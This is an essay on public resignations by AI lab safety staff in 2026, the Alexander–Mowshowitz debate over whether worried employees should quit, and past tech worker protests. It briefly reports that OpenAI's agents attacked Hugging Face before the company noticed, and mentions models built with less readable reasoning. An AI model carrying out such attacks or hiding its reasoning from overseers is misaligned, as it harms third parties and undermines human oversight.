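Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the "world is in peril". According to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), he said the safety team constantly faced pressure to "set aside what matters most" and mentioned bioterrorism among his concerns. He then left the industry to write poetry. Nobody has pointed to any change at Anthropic that resulted from his resignation.

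Sharma did not say which decision had gone wrong, who had applied the pressure, or what Anthropic should have done instead, so a legislator who took him seriously would not have known what to ask the company about. He may have been protecting colleagues or secrets he had promised to keep. But Robert O'Callahan managed to be specific without being indiscreet when he resigned from Google later in the year. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, O'Callahan said that his team at Google DeepMind was designing chips to make AI "much faster and cheaper", and that he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

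O'Callahan is in nearly the same position as the chip engineer imagined earlier. His statement is only a few lines long, but other chip designers can tell exactly which work he objected to and whether they do the same work. The statement is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, since designing chips gives him no special knowledge of how models behave.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, had led the writing of safety reports for 12 major releases and the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. He explained his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic*, titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", according to Business Today. He wants labs to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also wants scientists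 to learn how to make models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones.

To support his criticism, Robinson wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never, to his knowledge, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI can rebut this by naming such people, or address it by hiring some. Joshua Achiam, who still worked there, publicly called the criticism "substantial and correct" in a reply quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Achiam had no reason to dismiss Robinson as a doomsayer, because Robinson's main worries were about ordinary accidents.

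But OpenAI lost Robinson, who had written its safety reports. A successor who hid failed tests, as in the earlier example, could do serious harm. It is too soon to know whether Robinson's replacement will be more or less frank, and outsiders would struggle to tell because they see only the published reports.

### Alex Turner and the Pentagon

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, tried for months to change his employer's mind about military use before he left. In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Turner wanted Google to refuse unless the contract ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira that technical alignment research had gone "pretty awesome", although he thinks companies are developing AI too quickly.

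In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) recalls doubting that a mass resignation would work. He concluded that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because a few people who are hard to replace drive the work. He thought ten of those people might be enough, or perhaps just Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. He and some friends collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms and was fighting the government's retaliation. Turner sent a 25-page proposal for a safer contract to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff, but they never gave Turner an answer.

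Google signed the deal anyway, and Turner learned of it from a Signal group at 11:45 p.m. While still employed, he wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent it (Fortune, 2026). He left on 9 June and published his account in July. As far as anyone outside Google knows, his resignation did not change the contract's terms, but his account contains names, dates and promises that reporters can ask Google about.

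Turner had wanted Dean to threaten to resign, and guesses that he never did. Dean left Google that summer, but Turner admits that no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon deal. Google had already signed the deal by then, so a threat could no longer affect the negotiations. A star researcher who intends to leave over a deal has more influence if managers know this before they sign.

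In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner (2026) also challenges people who stay at a company to steer it. He asks when ethically minded insiders would ever win a binding restriction if they could not win one in the clearest case they were likely to face. This is a strong argument against relying on insiders to block a valuable contract, but it has less force against Shlegeris's ten employees, who are not trying to block anything. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, though Turner thinks the final terms were close to the worst he could imagine.

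### Jacob Coxon's week

Coxon resigned on Tuesday 8 September 2026 and explained why in a thread on X. He was 27, had spent three years on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, and was less well known than Leike or Sutskever. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He also asked lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different conditions, according to a translation of the thread in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. Nolan noted that on the same day OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

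The thread had nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). It had more than 115 million when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) interviewed him on Wednesday and 173 million by 25 September, so about two-thirds of the views came in roughly the first day. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC7, put the overnight audience at more than 100 million people, but one person can view a post several times.

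Hubinger and Marks backed Coxon almost at once. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Their support mattered because Coxon had revealed no documents, test results or hidden incidents. He offered only testimony that people in the industry were more frightened in private than in public. One former employee of four months could easily have been mistaken about that, but the claim is much harder to dismiss when the company's own head of alignment science agrees. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan for superintelligence was also one of the week's most useful pieces of information. Colleagues who stayed were therefore responsible for some of the effect that people attribute to Coxon's exit.

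Politicians responded on Wednesday. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said on the television programme *The View* that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). In the House, Ted Lieu called the thread "exhibit number 739" for his own bill, which would require AI systems to have an off switch that people control. By Thursday a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

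By Friday dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. But *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) found no sign that the Republicans who ran the House agreed. The House had only four days of business left before the November elections, and its Speaker had scheduled a bill on data centres. A senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Three House Democrats asked the Speaker in a letter to cancel the recess until Congress had passed measures on AI, according to TRT Haber's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı*.

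On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for AI development to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. Within days, Donald Trump replied by calling the claim that AI would take over the world a "Hoax". Also on 12 September, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill. However, International Business Times had described Cruz and Sanders as working on separate legislation. Either way, a bill with three supporters would need many more votes to become law.

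### What the polls show

Most American voters wanted AI to slow down long before they had heard of Coxon. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a July 2023 YouGov survey for a think tank that favours caution, in which 72% of voters preferred slower development and 8% wanted it faster. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid progress.

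The polls taken after Coxon resigned look similar. A survey of 2,051 adults a week later found that most wanted AI to slow down and very few wanted it to stop, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The percentages cannot show a trend because the pollsters asked different questions, but nothing in them suggests that Coxon changed public opinion.

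He may have helped make people care more about an opinion they already held. David Shor, who runs the polling firm Blue Rose Research, found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week that September as in the previous year. Even then it ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime. Politicians have little to fear from ignoring an issue ranked that low, which may help explain why the House leadership did not change its plans.

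### How much did he cause?

Leike's resignation is the most useful comparison. Leike, who was more senior than Coxon, said much the same thing in May 2024, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Sharma's post reached about a million in two days. Coxon was the least prominent of the three and had no stronger evidence, so much of the difference must come from when he spoke.

Much had happened by then, including the Hugging Face attack and the lab employees' letter in July. Coxon thinks people listened because they had seen the cyberattacks. Lichtenberg adds that most Americans had turned against new data centres during 2026, so many people already had a grievance against AI companies. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. If that is part of the explanation, the thread's popularity is no evidence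 that its warning was right.

The chief executives also had their own reasons. Amodei had said at the Davos summit in January that AI progress was too fast. Anthropic had proposed a collective slowdown in June, according to the archive of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Axios reported that, only days before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had described AI as entering a frightening phase. Amodei might have published the same essay that month anyway. The timing suggests at most that Coxon made it harder for him and his rivals to put off the subject.

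Still, the Hugging Face attack and the July letter had been public for weeks without producing anything like the reaction of that September week, and Coxon is the obvious candidate for what set it off. But the replacement argument applies to public resignations as well as to jobs. If he had said nothing, another resignation or another escaped agent might have had a similar effect. If Robinson's essay would have done so a month later, Coxon's counterfactual impact was to bring the attention forward by a month. That matters shortly before an election, but it is far less than everything that happened after he posted.

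That attention may have had longer-term effects. Kokotajlo testified to the Senate that autumn, and Turner submitted a statement to the same hearing calling for whistleblower protection and prompt reports of accidents. In November, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the midterm elections had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. No one has separated Coxon's influence on these events from that of the attacks, the lawsuits and the data centres.

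### Why the next resignation may count for less

Coxon's success was unusual. Lichtenberg counts at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023, and only Coxon's drew an immediate response from both parties. The true success rate is lower than one in five, because the list leaves out resignations that attracted no notice. Someone deciding whether to resign should ask whether she would still be glad she had done it if only a few hundred people read her reasons.

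Repetition also weakens public resignations. Robinson began his essay by admitting that they had become "something of a cliché". A tenth researcher who says that AI might kill everyone adds little to what the first nine said, particularly if their example moved her to resign. People who copy one another are weaker evidence than people who reach the same conclusion independently. Robinson added something because his job and his worry were different. One admirer called his essay the best of its kind so far because it dealt with safety in practical terms.

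Critics are also ready to attack people who resign publicly. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted the attacks on people who warn about AI into nine kinds, such as calling them a doomsday cult or linking them to the political left. Each kind rose sharply after Coxon resigned. Johnston traces much of this to accounts connected with the AI industry and the White House, though some of the busiest critics had no known ties to either. He himself campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, and because he searched for accounts making these attacks, his sample cannot show how common such views are. Still, anyone who resigns publicly now can expect strangers to search their past for political connections.

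The accusation that people resign for publicity is hard to disprove, because a resignation can bring fame, invitations and job offers. Giving something up to leave is some evidence of sincerity. Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, while most people who had earlier left other companies had worked long enough to keep theirs. He disclosed that he still owns shares in OpenAI, which give him a financial interest in Anthropic's main rival, although he criticised both companies and called for a slowdown that could cost OpenAI money.

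Motives matter less when readers can check the claim. Seeking attention would not change whether Robinson's sentence about never meeting a reactor engineer was true. Coxon's claim about private fear needed Hubinger and Marks to confirm it. When someone's statement can't be checked and no colleague supports it, readers can judge it only by her character, which few of them know.

Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. That is less dramatic than "gambling with our lives", and a critic could quote it against him. But it let readers judge his warning as a forecast rather than a report of misconduct he had witnessed.

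## Should you stop if competitors will not?

By autumn 2026, more and more people were urging lab employees to follow Coxon's example by stopping work on advanced AI and saying why, without waiting for rival labs to slow down first. In "Against SURA", a post on LessWrong, Scott Alexander called this advice "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" and argued against it.

Alexander's definition of SURA, which Mowshowitz quotes in his reply, covers companies, employees and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that controlling advanced AI is a grave problem. Under SURA, such a company must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. Its employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if their lab is better than its competitors. A country that shares the worry should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others, such as China,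 carry on. Alexander says supporters of SURA think this is the only ethical course and have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

Few people probably hold all of these views. Someone can want an engineer to leave her lab without wanting the United States to ban AI by itself, and some pause campaigners ask only for a slowdown that governments would enforce on everyone. Bengio urges researchers to leave but does not condemn those who stay. So Alexander could be right that stopping unilaterally is not the only ethical course, and a particular engineer might still do more good by leaving.

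### Plan A and Plan C

Alexander divides the possible strategies into Plan A, which is to work for a coordinated pause, and Plan C, which is everything else. A coordinated pause is a halt or slowdown that binds all the main competitors at once. He supports Plan A but wants to be ready if it fails.

A coordinated pause would probably depend on controlling computer chips, since training a leading model takes an enormous number of them. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes rules that would make chip factories, their customers and data centres register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips, and data centres would need strong defences against cyberattack. Alexander mentions someone who had to keep reminding technologists that governments had regulated eggs or milk like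 this for fifty years. That is a fair reply to people who say that only a dictatorship could enforce the rules, but food inspectors work within one country, while a pause would need countries that distrust each other to accept checks on their most valuable industry. Rodriguez (2026) also pointed out in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode that researchers keep finding ways to train good models with fewer chips. A limit on computing power would therefore slow progress less each year unless governments tightened it.

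Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists among the main objections to the plan that America would never do it and that China would never do it. AI companies have been slightly more open to stopping. In March 2026, protesters asked the labs to pledge to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to stop too. According to Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 424* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already informally agreed to something similar in principle, and Anthropic had expressed interest without committing itself. Alexander called the pledge a reasonable request, but so unlikely to happen that the protest would mainly raise awareness.

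By late November, OpenAI was proposing a way to measure the pace of the AI race. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that it had published figures on how pre-training had improved its models' "perplexity", a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and had asked other labs to do the same. Labs could use such figures to agree on a limit to how fast they advance, though they would have to trust one another's figures or let somebody check them.

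Plan C includes any future without a global pause, even one in which the most reckless company wins. Alexander hopes for a better version, which Vitalik Buterin sets out. In it, the careful labs race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They then release it at the last moment before less careful labs catch up.

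The plan could fail at each step. The careful labs might not notice when they reach the dangerous point, just as OpenAI says it did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. Their lead might also be too short. Rodriguez explains that a lab that pauses for a month today gives its rivals about a month. But once AI systems can do all AI research, a rival could make several months' progress in that time. If a rival's AI did three months' worth of today's research every month, a six-month lead would last only two months.

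The lab in front could also use thousands of copies of its own model for safety research. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander asked whether alignment would be too hard even for 10,000 copies of GPT-6 working for "a subjective century", meaning a hundred years of thinking done in much less time. If the copies could solve it, two months might be enough. But the lab can't rely on their safety research if nobody can yet tell whether the copies are trustworthy.

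A safe system would not protect people from a dangerous one that a rival releases a few weeks later, unless it could defend against that system or help governments stop it. The careful labs would therefore need to turn a brief lead into lasting protection, and they would hold a great deal of power while doing so.

### Why Alexander wants worried staff to stay

Alexander's case, as Mowshowitz summarises it, runs roughly like this:

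1. A coordinated pause would be the best outcome, but it probably won't happen.
2. A large part of humanity's chance of survival therefore lies in futures without a pause.
3. In those futures, survival depends on labs whose leaders and staff take alignment seriously.
4. If those people leave and those labs stop, less careful ones will lead.
5. This does more harm than the departures do good by making a pause more likely.
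6. So worried people should campaign for a pause, but they should not all leave the labs in the meantime.

The third premise is about influence. In the same forum comment, Alexander said it seemed obvious that AI companies were open to persuasion, because they already had alignment teams and presumably held budget meetings to decide how much those teams should get. A worried employee can argue for more at the next meeting. But even if the company agrees, it may not deliver, as when OpenAI broke its promise of computing power to its Superalignment team.

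Alexander thinks mass departures would make a pause less likely. One possible reason is that employees influence what a lab tells the government. If everyone who fears AI has left, the lab may hide accidents and lobby against regulation, and legislators will have fewer experts at the lab who share those fears to consult. But former employees can also speak to legislators, and more freely.

### Mowshowitz's reply

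Mowshowitz accepts much of this argument. He agrees that the world should prepare for futures without a pause, since nobody knows whether there will be one, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also says their practical differences are smaller than they look. But he denies that every person or group must therefore both work towards a pause and prepare for futures without one. Some can campaign for a pause while others make the labs safer.

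He also distinguishes between everyone leaving and a few more people leaving. In the earlier example of ten safety researchers looking for a dangerous flaw, one departure lowers the chance of somebody noticing it by only about two percentage points. If nine leave, the chance falls from 89% to 20%, and if all ten leave, nobody is looking. The first departure could still attract attention, while later ones do much more harm and may attract less attention if the public tires of resignations. Alexander's argument is therefore much stronger against a mass exodus than against the next resignation.

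Mowshowitz suspects that departures on a reasonable scale would improve the chances of survival even without a pause, though he says this is unclear. A resignation might, for example, frighten managers into giving the remaining safety staff more resources. If so, Alexander is wrong to assume that whatever helps the campaign for a pause harms the labs' safety work.

Alexander argues that SURA makes sense only to people who hold some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is nearly hopeless during a race, that racing is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, or that resignations help to bring about a pause. Mowshowitz replies that there could be other reasons, so refuting all four beliefs would not settle the question. He is unsure how hard alignment is, and adds that building superintelligence could end in disaster even if alignment were solved.

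He is much surer about resignations, claiming in one heading that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm "Obviously Works". This does get attention, as Coxon showed, but nobody has shown that a resignation made a coordinated pause more likely. His claim that capabilities work uses up time is easier to defend, because faster progress leaves less time for safety research and for negotiations between governments. But on the earlier rough estimate, an average researcher's departure would save only an hour or two a year, so this matters much more when a company stops than when one employee leaves.

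### The dispute in one inequality

Some algebra shows how people who accept most of the same facts can still disagree. Let *P* be the chance of a coordinated pause, *A* the chance that humanity survives if there is one, and *C* the chance that it survives if there isn't. The overall chance of survival is *PA* + (1 − *P*)*C*. Now suppose that a wave of departures raises *P* by *x* and lowers *C* by *y*. The overall chance becomes (*P* + *x*)(*A*) + (1 − *P* − *x*)(*C* − *y*), so the departures help if

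*x*(*A* − *C*) > (1 − *P* − *x*)*y*

The left side is the benefit of making a pause more likely, and the right side is the harm done in futures without one. Nobody knows the real values, but suppose for illustration that a pause has a 20% chance of happening (*P* = 0.2), that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if it does (*A* = 0.9), and that the departures make a pause two percentage points more likely (*x* = 0.02). The table shows the results for three invented values of *C*.

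| Chance of survival without a pause (*C*) | Overall chance of survival before the departures | Share of that chance from futures without a pause | Departures help if *y* is below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.86 | 79% | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 73% | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 31% | 0.02 |

The value of *C* depends mainly on how hard alignment is and how well the labs would handle it during a race. Suppose the departures would reduce *C* by a twentieth of its value. Someone who thinks *C* is 0.6 would expect it to fall by 0.03, which is far too much for the departures to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks it is 0.1 would expect it to fall by only 0.005 and would favour them. These two people could agree about everything else, including how much influence worried staff have.

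This also means that the most frightened employees have the strongest reason to leave, if they are trying to maximise the chance of survival. An employee who thinks AI has a 10% or 15% chance of killing everyone is near the top row of the table, where even a tiny loss of safety inside the labs outweighs a slightly better chance of a pause. Someone who thinks a race means almost certain death has very little to lose by leaving.

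The likelihood of a pause makes fairly little difference. If *P* were 0.02 instead of 0.2 and *C* were 0.6, the departures would help if *y* were below about 0.006 instead of 0.008. An employee who justifies staying by saying that a pause is very unlikely therefore also has to think that departures would hardly change its chances. That may well be true if the two governments are determined to race, since a few resignations would not change their minds.

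The size of *x* depends on politics, such as whether frightened former employees can get legislators to act, while the size of *y* depends on how much worried staff achieve inside a lab. Either number could be negative. If Alexander is right that departures hurt the campaign for a pause, *x* is negative, and departures do only harm unless they improve safety in some other way. If Mowshowitz is right that moderate departures help even without a pause, *y* is negative, and those departures are worthwhile as long as they don't make a pause less likely.

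One person's resignation changes the chance of a pause and the chance of surviving without one only slightly, but the ratio between the two changes is what matters. She would need to raise the chance of a pause by about 2.7 times as much as she lowered the chance of surviving without one if *C* is 0.6, and by about the same amount if *C* is 0.1.

That ratio depends on her job. If a pre-training engineer never objects to anything, her lab becomes no less careful when she leaves, so *y* is close to zero and almost any effect on public opinion justifies leaving. For an alignment researcher who has twice stopped a dangerous launch, *y* is much larger, though her warning would probably not be much more persuasive than the engineer's. This is a good reason to reject the part of SURA on which all worried employees should quit regardless of their role, and an equally good reason not to tell all of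 them to stay. Coxon did capabilities work, so when he left, the lab's safety effort lost little more than his ability to object from inside.

The variables also affect one another. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #194*, in November 2026, after a METR report on how much AI was speeding up AI research, Paul Christiano said there was a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", and Daniel Kokotajlo's main scenario had AI research accelerating explosively in 2027. Mowshowitz thought many people had changed their forecasts too much in response. If the shorter forecasts are right, governments have less time to agree on a pause, which lowers *P* and probably *x*. But labs also have less time to learn how to make their systems safe, which lowers *C* and makes a pause more valuable.

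### When a company or country stops first

A company that stopped would have a much larger effect than an employee who left. Supporters of a unilateral shutdown imagine a leading lab announcing that it does not know how to make its technology safe and refuses to be the one that kills everybody. They argue that the excuse "someone else will build it" does not account for how others would react to the announcement. Governments would find it much harder to dismiss than a warning from a company that keeps selling the product, and rival labs might start to believe a joint slowdown was possible.

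Critics reply that if a safety-minded company closed, its safety research would end, and its customers and many of its engineers would go to its rivals. The company could prevent some of this by staying open but no longer training more powerful models, and spending its remaining money on safety research and on campaigning for a pause. Much of that research could use existing models. But the company would eventually run out of money, and researchers who could not study the newest systems might miss dangers that only those systems pose.

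A lab's shutdown would send a clear message only if people believed the stated reason for it. Many would assume that a smaller lab was losing money and using ethics as an excuse, so perhaps only OpenAI or Anthropic would be taken seriously. Leaders who reject stopping now could still tell employees what would make them stop later. If they can't describe any such circumstances, employees have little reason to think the lab would ever stop.

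Governments have sometimes stopped an arms programme before their rivals agreed to. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests, though they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. In 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. The Soviet government signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

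The cases differed in how easily each side could catch the other cheating. Countries can detect an atmospheric nuclear explosion from far away, but a biological weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory. AI is in between, because a huge data centre is hard to hide but a better training method is not. The United States also gave up fairly little by stopping first, since Kennedy could still test underground and Nixon still had nuclear weapons. An AI lab that stopped would give up most of its business. That would make its sincerity more convincing, but it is also why its leaders are so unlikely to stop.

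### Reasons the numbers leave out

An employee who thinks it is wrong in itself to build something that could kill everyone doesn't need to estimate *x* or *y* before giving up capabilities work. But that principle would not obviously apply to a colleague who only tests models for danger. SURA calls for that colleague to quit too, so its supporters need a further reason, such as complicity or the political effect of a mass departure.

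The calculation also covers only survival. If a careful lab carried out Plan C perfectly and its AI protected everyone from extinction, the few people who controlled that AI could still decide how everyone else lives. Someone who trusts a particular lab to prevent extinction can therefore object to letting it choose everybody's future. Buterin worries about a small group in one country choosing who will be "a second-class, first-class and business-class citizen", though he says he has only medium confidence in any of his conclusions and thinks anyone more certain about where AI is heading is crazy.

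Buterin's main argument against Plan C uses one of Alexander's own essays against him. In the 2010s, Alexander called reasoned debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for both. Buterin connects this with a moral rule, similar to Immanuel Kant's, that we should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. "Debate honestly" passes this test, but "get ahead of the others because we are the good guys" fails because dangerous or merely mistaken people can follow it with equal confidence.

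Alexander answered, in a reply that Pace quotes, that he does favour mutual bargains. If governments will not agree to a pause, his second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to agree. If that fails too, he sees no reason to pressure the better side into surrendering. He compares this to staying on Twitter, which he hates and wishes nobody used, because bad people would dominate public debate if all the good ones left.

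Unlike staying on Twitter, the actions in Pace's nuclear example make it much more likely that everyone will die. One country is secretly building enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, so that it can gain power by threatening to use them. A second country finds out and starts building its own, planning to seize power first and then disarm its rival. Pace asks whether a government that had already foiled the first country should reward or punish the second. Like his Mexican case, the example is a better guide for governments than for employees.

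Alexander's answer rebuts the charge that he simply wants good people to race. But any lab can follow the rule "bargain first, then race if bargaining fails", and a lab that wants to race has a reason to give up on bargaining early. A rule that required public, checkable commitments would be harder to abuse. A lab could promise to stop if named rivals stopped, say how an inspector would verify this, and publish its attempts to reach an agreement.

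Such commitments matter because Plan C requires outsiders to trust a promise about the future. A lab that is racing now in order to pause later looks the same as a lab that is only racing. If its rivals don't believe it will pause, they have more reason to speed up, and a coordinated pause becomes less likely. In the inequality, the attempt to raise *C* would then lower *P*.

### If every lab thinks it is the careful one

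Several AI labs were meant to be safer alternatives to existing ones. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI later that year. In 2021, former OpenAI employees who wanted to put more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic. Starting a new lab made sense to people who distrusted the leading one, but it also added a competitor each time. Nobody can know whether AI would be more dangerous now if Google had faced fewer rivals, because Google might have been less careful but also under less pressure to hurry.

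People can also talk themselves into this reasoning. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post comparing coordination with trying to build superintelligence safely, separates people who sincerely want to help humanity from people who want status and have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they would do it most safely. The post argues that the two groups often share a community, so the sincere people pick up the others' reluctance to support coordination. It presents this as a simplified picture and has no data on the size of either group. An employee can hardly tell by introspection which group she is in, since both would give the same explanation for staying.

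Labs may also relax their precautions because they fear what their competitors will do. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 to allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. If several labs had such a clause, the least careful of them could lower the standard for all. An employee who stays because her lab is more careful should find out whether it would remain so if a rival took fewer precautions.

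A lab that is more careful than its competitors may still not be careful enough. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best available and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". He thought Anthropic looked good if the problems were hard but within reach of its methods, and that things looked grim for everyone if the problems were beyond those methods. *C* would be higher with such a lab in the lead than with a worse one, but it might still be very low.

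A careful lab can also damage the prospects of Plan A. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that, under the draft law Anthropic had privately promoted, an order to stop training a model would have expired after 45 days, and the government would then have had to prove its whole case again. He was unsure whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would have counted as an imminent enough danger. A lab might reasonably want courts to check an official's power to shut it down, but if it uses its influence to make a halt harder to impose, helping it to stay ahead lowers the chance of a pause.

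An employee who stays because of Plan C can check whether her lab is following it. The lab's leaders should be able to say which capabilities would make them pause, and they should already be discussing a pause with the other careful labs. They should also have decided how much of their computing power they would move to safety research when the pause began. If they have done none of this, her work is widening a lead that the lab has no plan for using.

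Employees may be able to make some of these arrangements themselves. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Alexander suggests that if OpenAI staff were told to build a model with less readable reasoning because Anthropic would otherwise build one first, they could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would refuse too. If both groups refused, neither lab could use the other as its reason for going ahead.

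## What AI and technology staff have won by acting together

Employees of AI labs and other technology companies have acted together several times since 2018, through petitions, threats to leave and a union drive. Nobody is known to have tried the joint refusal by OpenAI and Anthropic staff that Alexander imagines. The well-known cases are few and not a random sample. Reporters may never have heard about petitions that managers ignored or private complaints that managers quickly accepted.

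### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Google was a contractor, and most of its staff found out from press reports in March 2018. About 4,000 of them, a little under 5% of the workforce, eventually signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology".

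The letter contained no threat, but about a dozen employees resigned. Nine engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates a group of computers from other networks. Google needed this feature to win more sensitive military work. Bloomberg reported that managers postponed building it.

In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. It also published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms, but allowed other military work. The staff had won the cancellation and part of the policy they wanted. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million to Google at the time, so giving it up cost little, although internal emails showed hopes of as much as $250 million a year.

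The protest took Google out of Maven but did not stop the project, much as the replacement argument would predict. Palantir was among the companies that worked on it. Losing Google may have delayed Maven, but nobody has measured by how much. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* cites an estimate that Maven now lets 20 people do targeting work that once took 2,000. The US military has reportedly used it to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

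Google later returned to military work. In 2021 it and Amazon took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. Employees held sit-ins against Nimbus in 2024, and Google fired 28 people who took part in the protests, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). Google now also sells air-gapped computing. In February 2025 it removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website, less than seven years after making it.

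### OpenAI's staff bring back Sam Altman

The strongest threat AI staff have made so far was meant to get a chief executive reinstated, not to slow AI down. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday evening, about 740 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, appoint two new independent directors, and resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they might leave for Microsoft, which had just hired both men and offered a job to everyone at OpenAI.

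Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats, and the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. Altman was still running the company in autumn 2026.

Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. Staff could all move together and keep being paid, so nobody had to risk unemployment or go first. The board could not replace 95% of its workforce. One director, Helen Toner, had reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. But the same people would have built the same technology at Microsoft, where the directors had no control over it.

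The signatories may have been partly bluffing. Business Insider later reported that few of them wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employee shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. Investors were pressing for his return too. The letter shows how much a united workforce can do in a few days, but staff would probably find it much harder to unite behind a safety demand that lowered the value of their shares.

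### A Right to Warn

Thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, "A Right to Warn", in June 2024, less than three weeks after Kelsey Piper revealed OpenAI's exit agreements. They wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, as The Spokesman-Review reported. Only five of the thirteen still worked at a lab, and four of those signed anonymously, so the group could hardly threaten to walk out.

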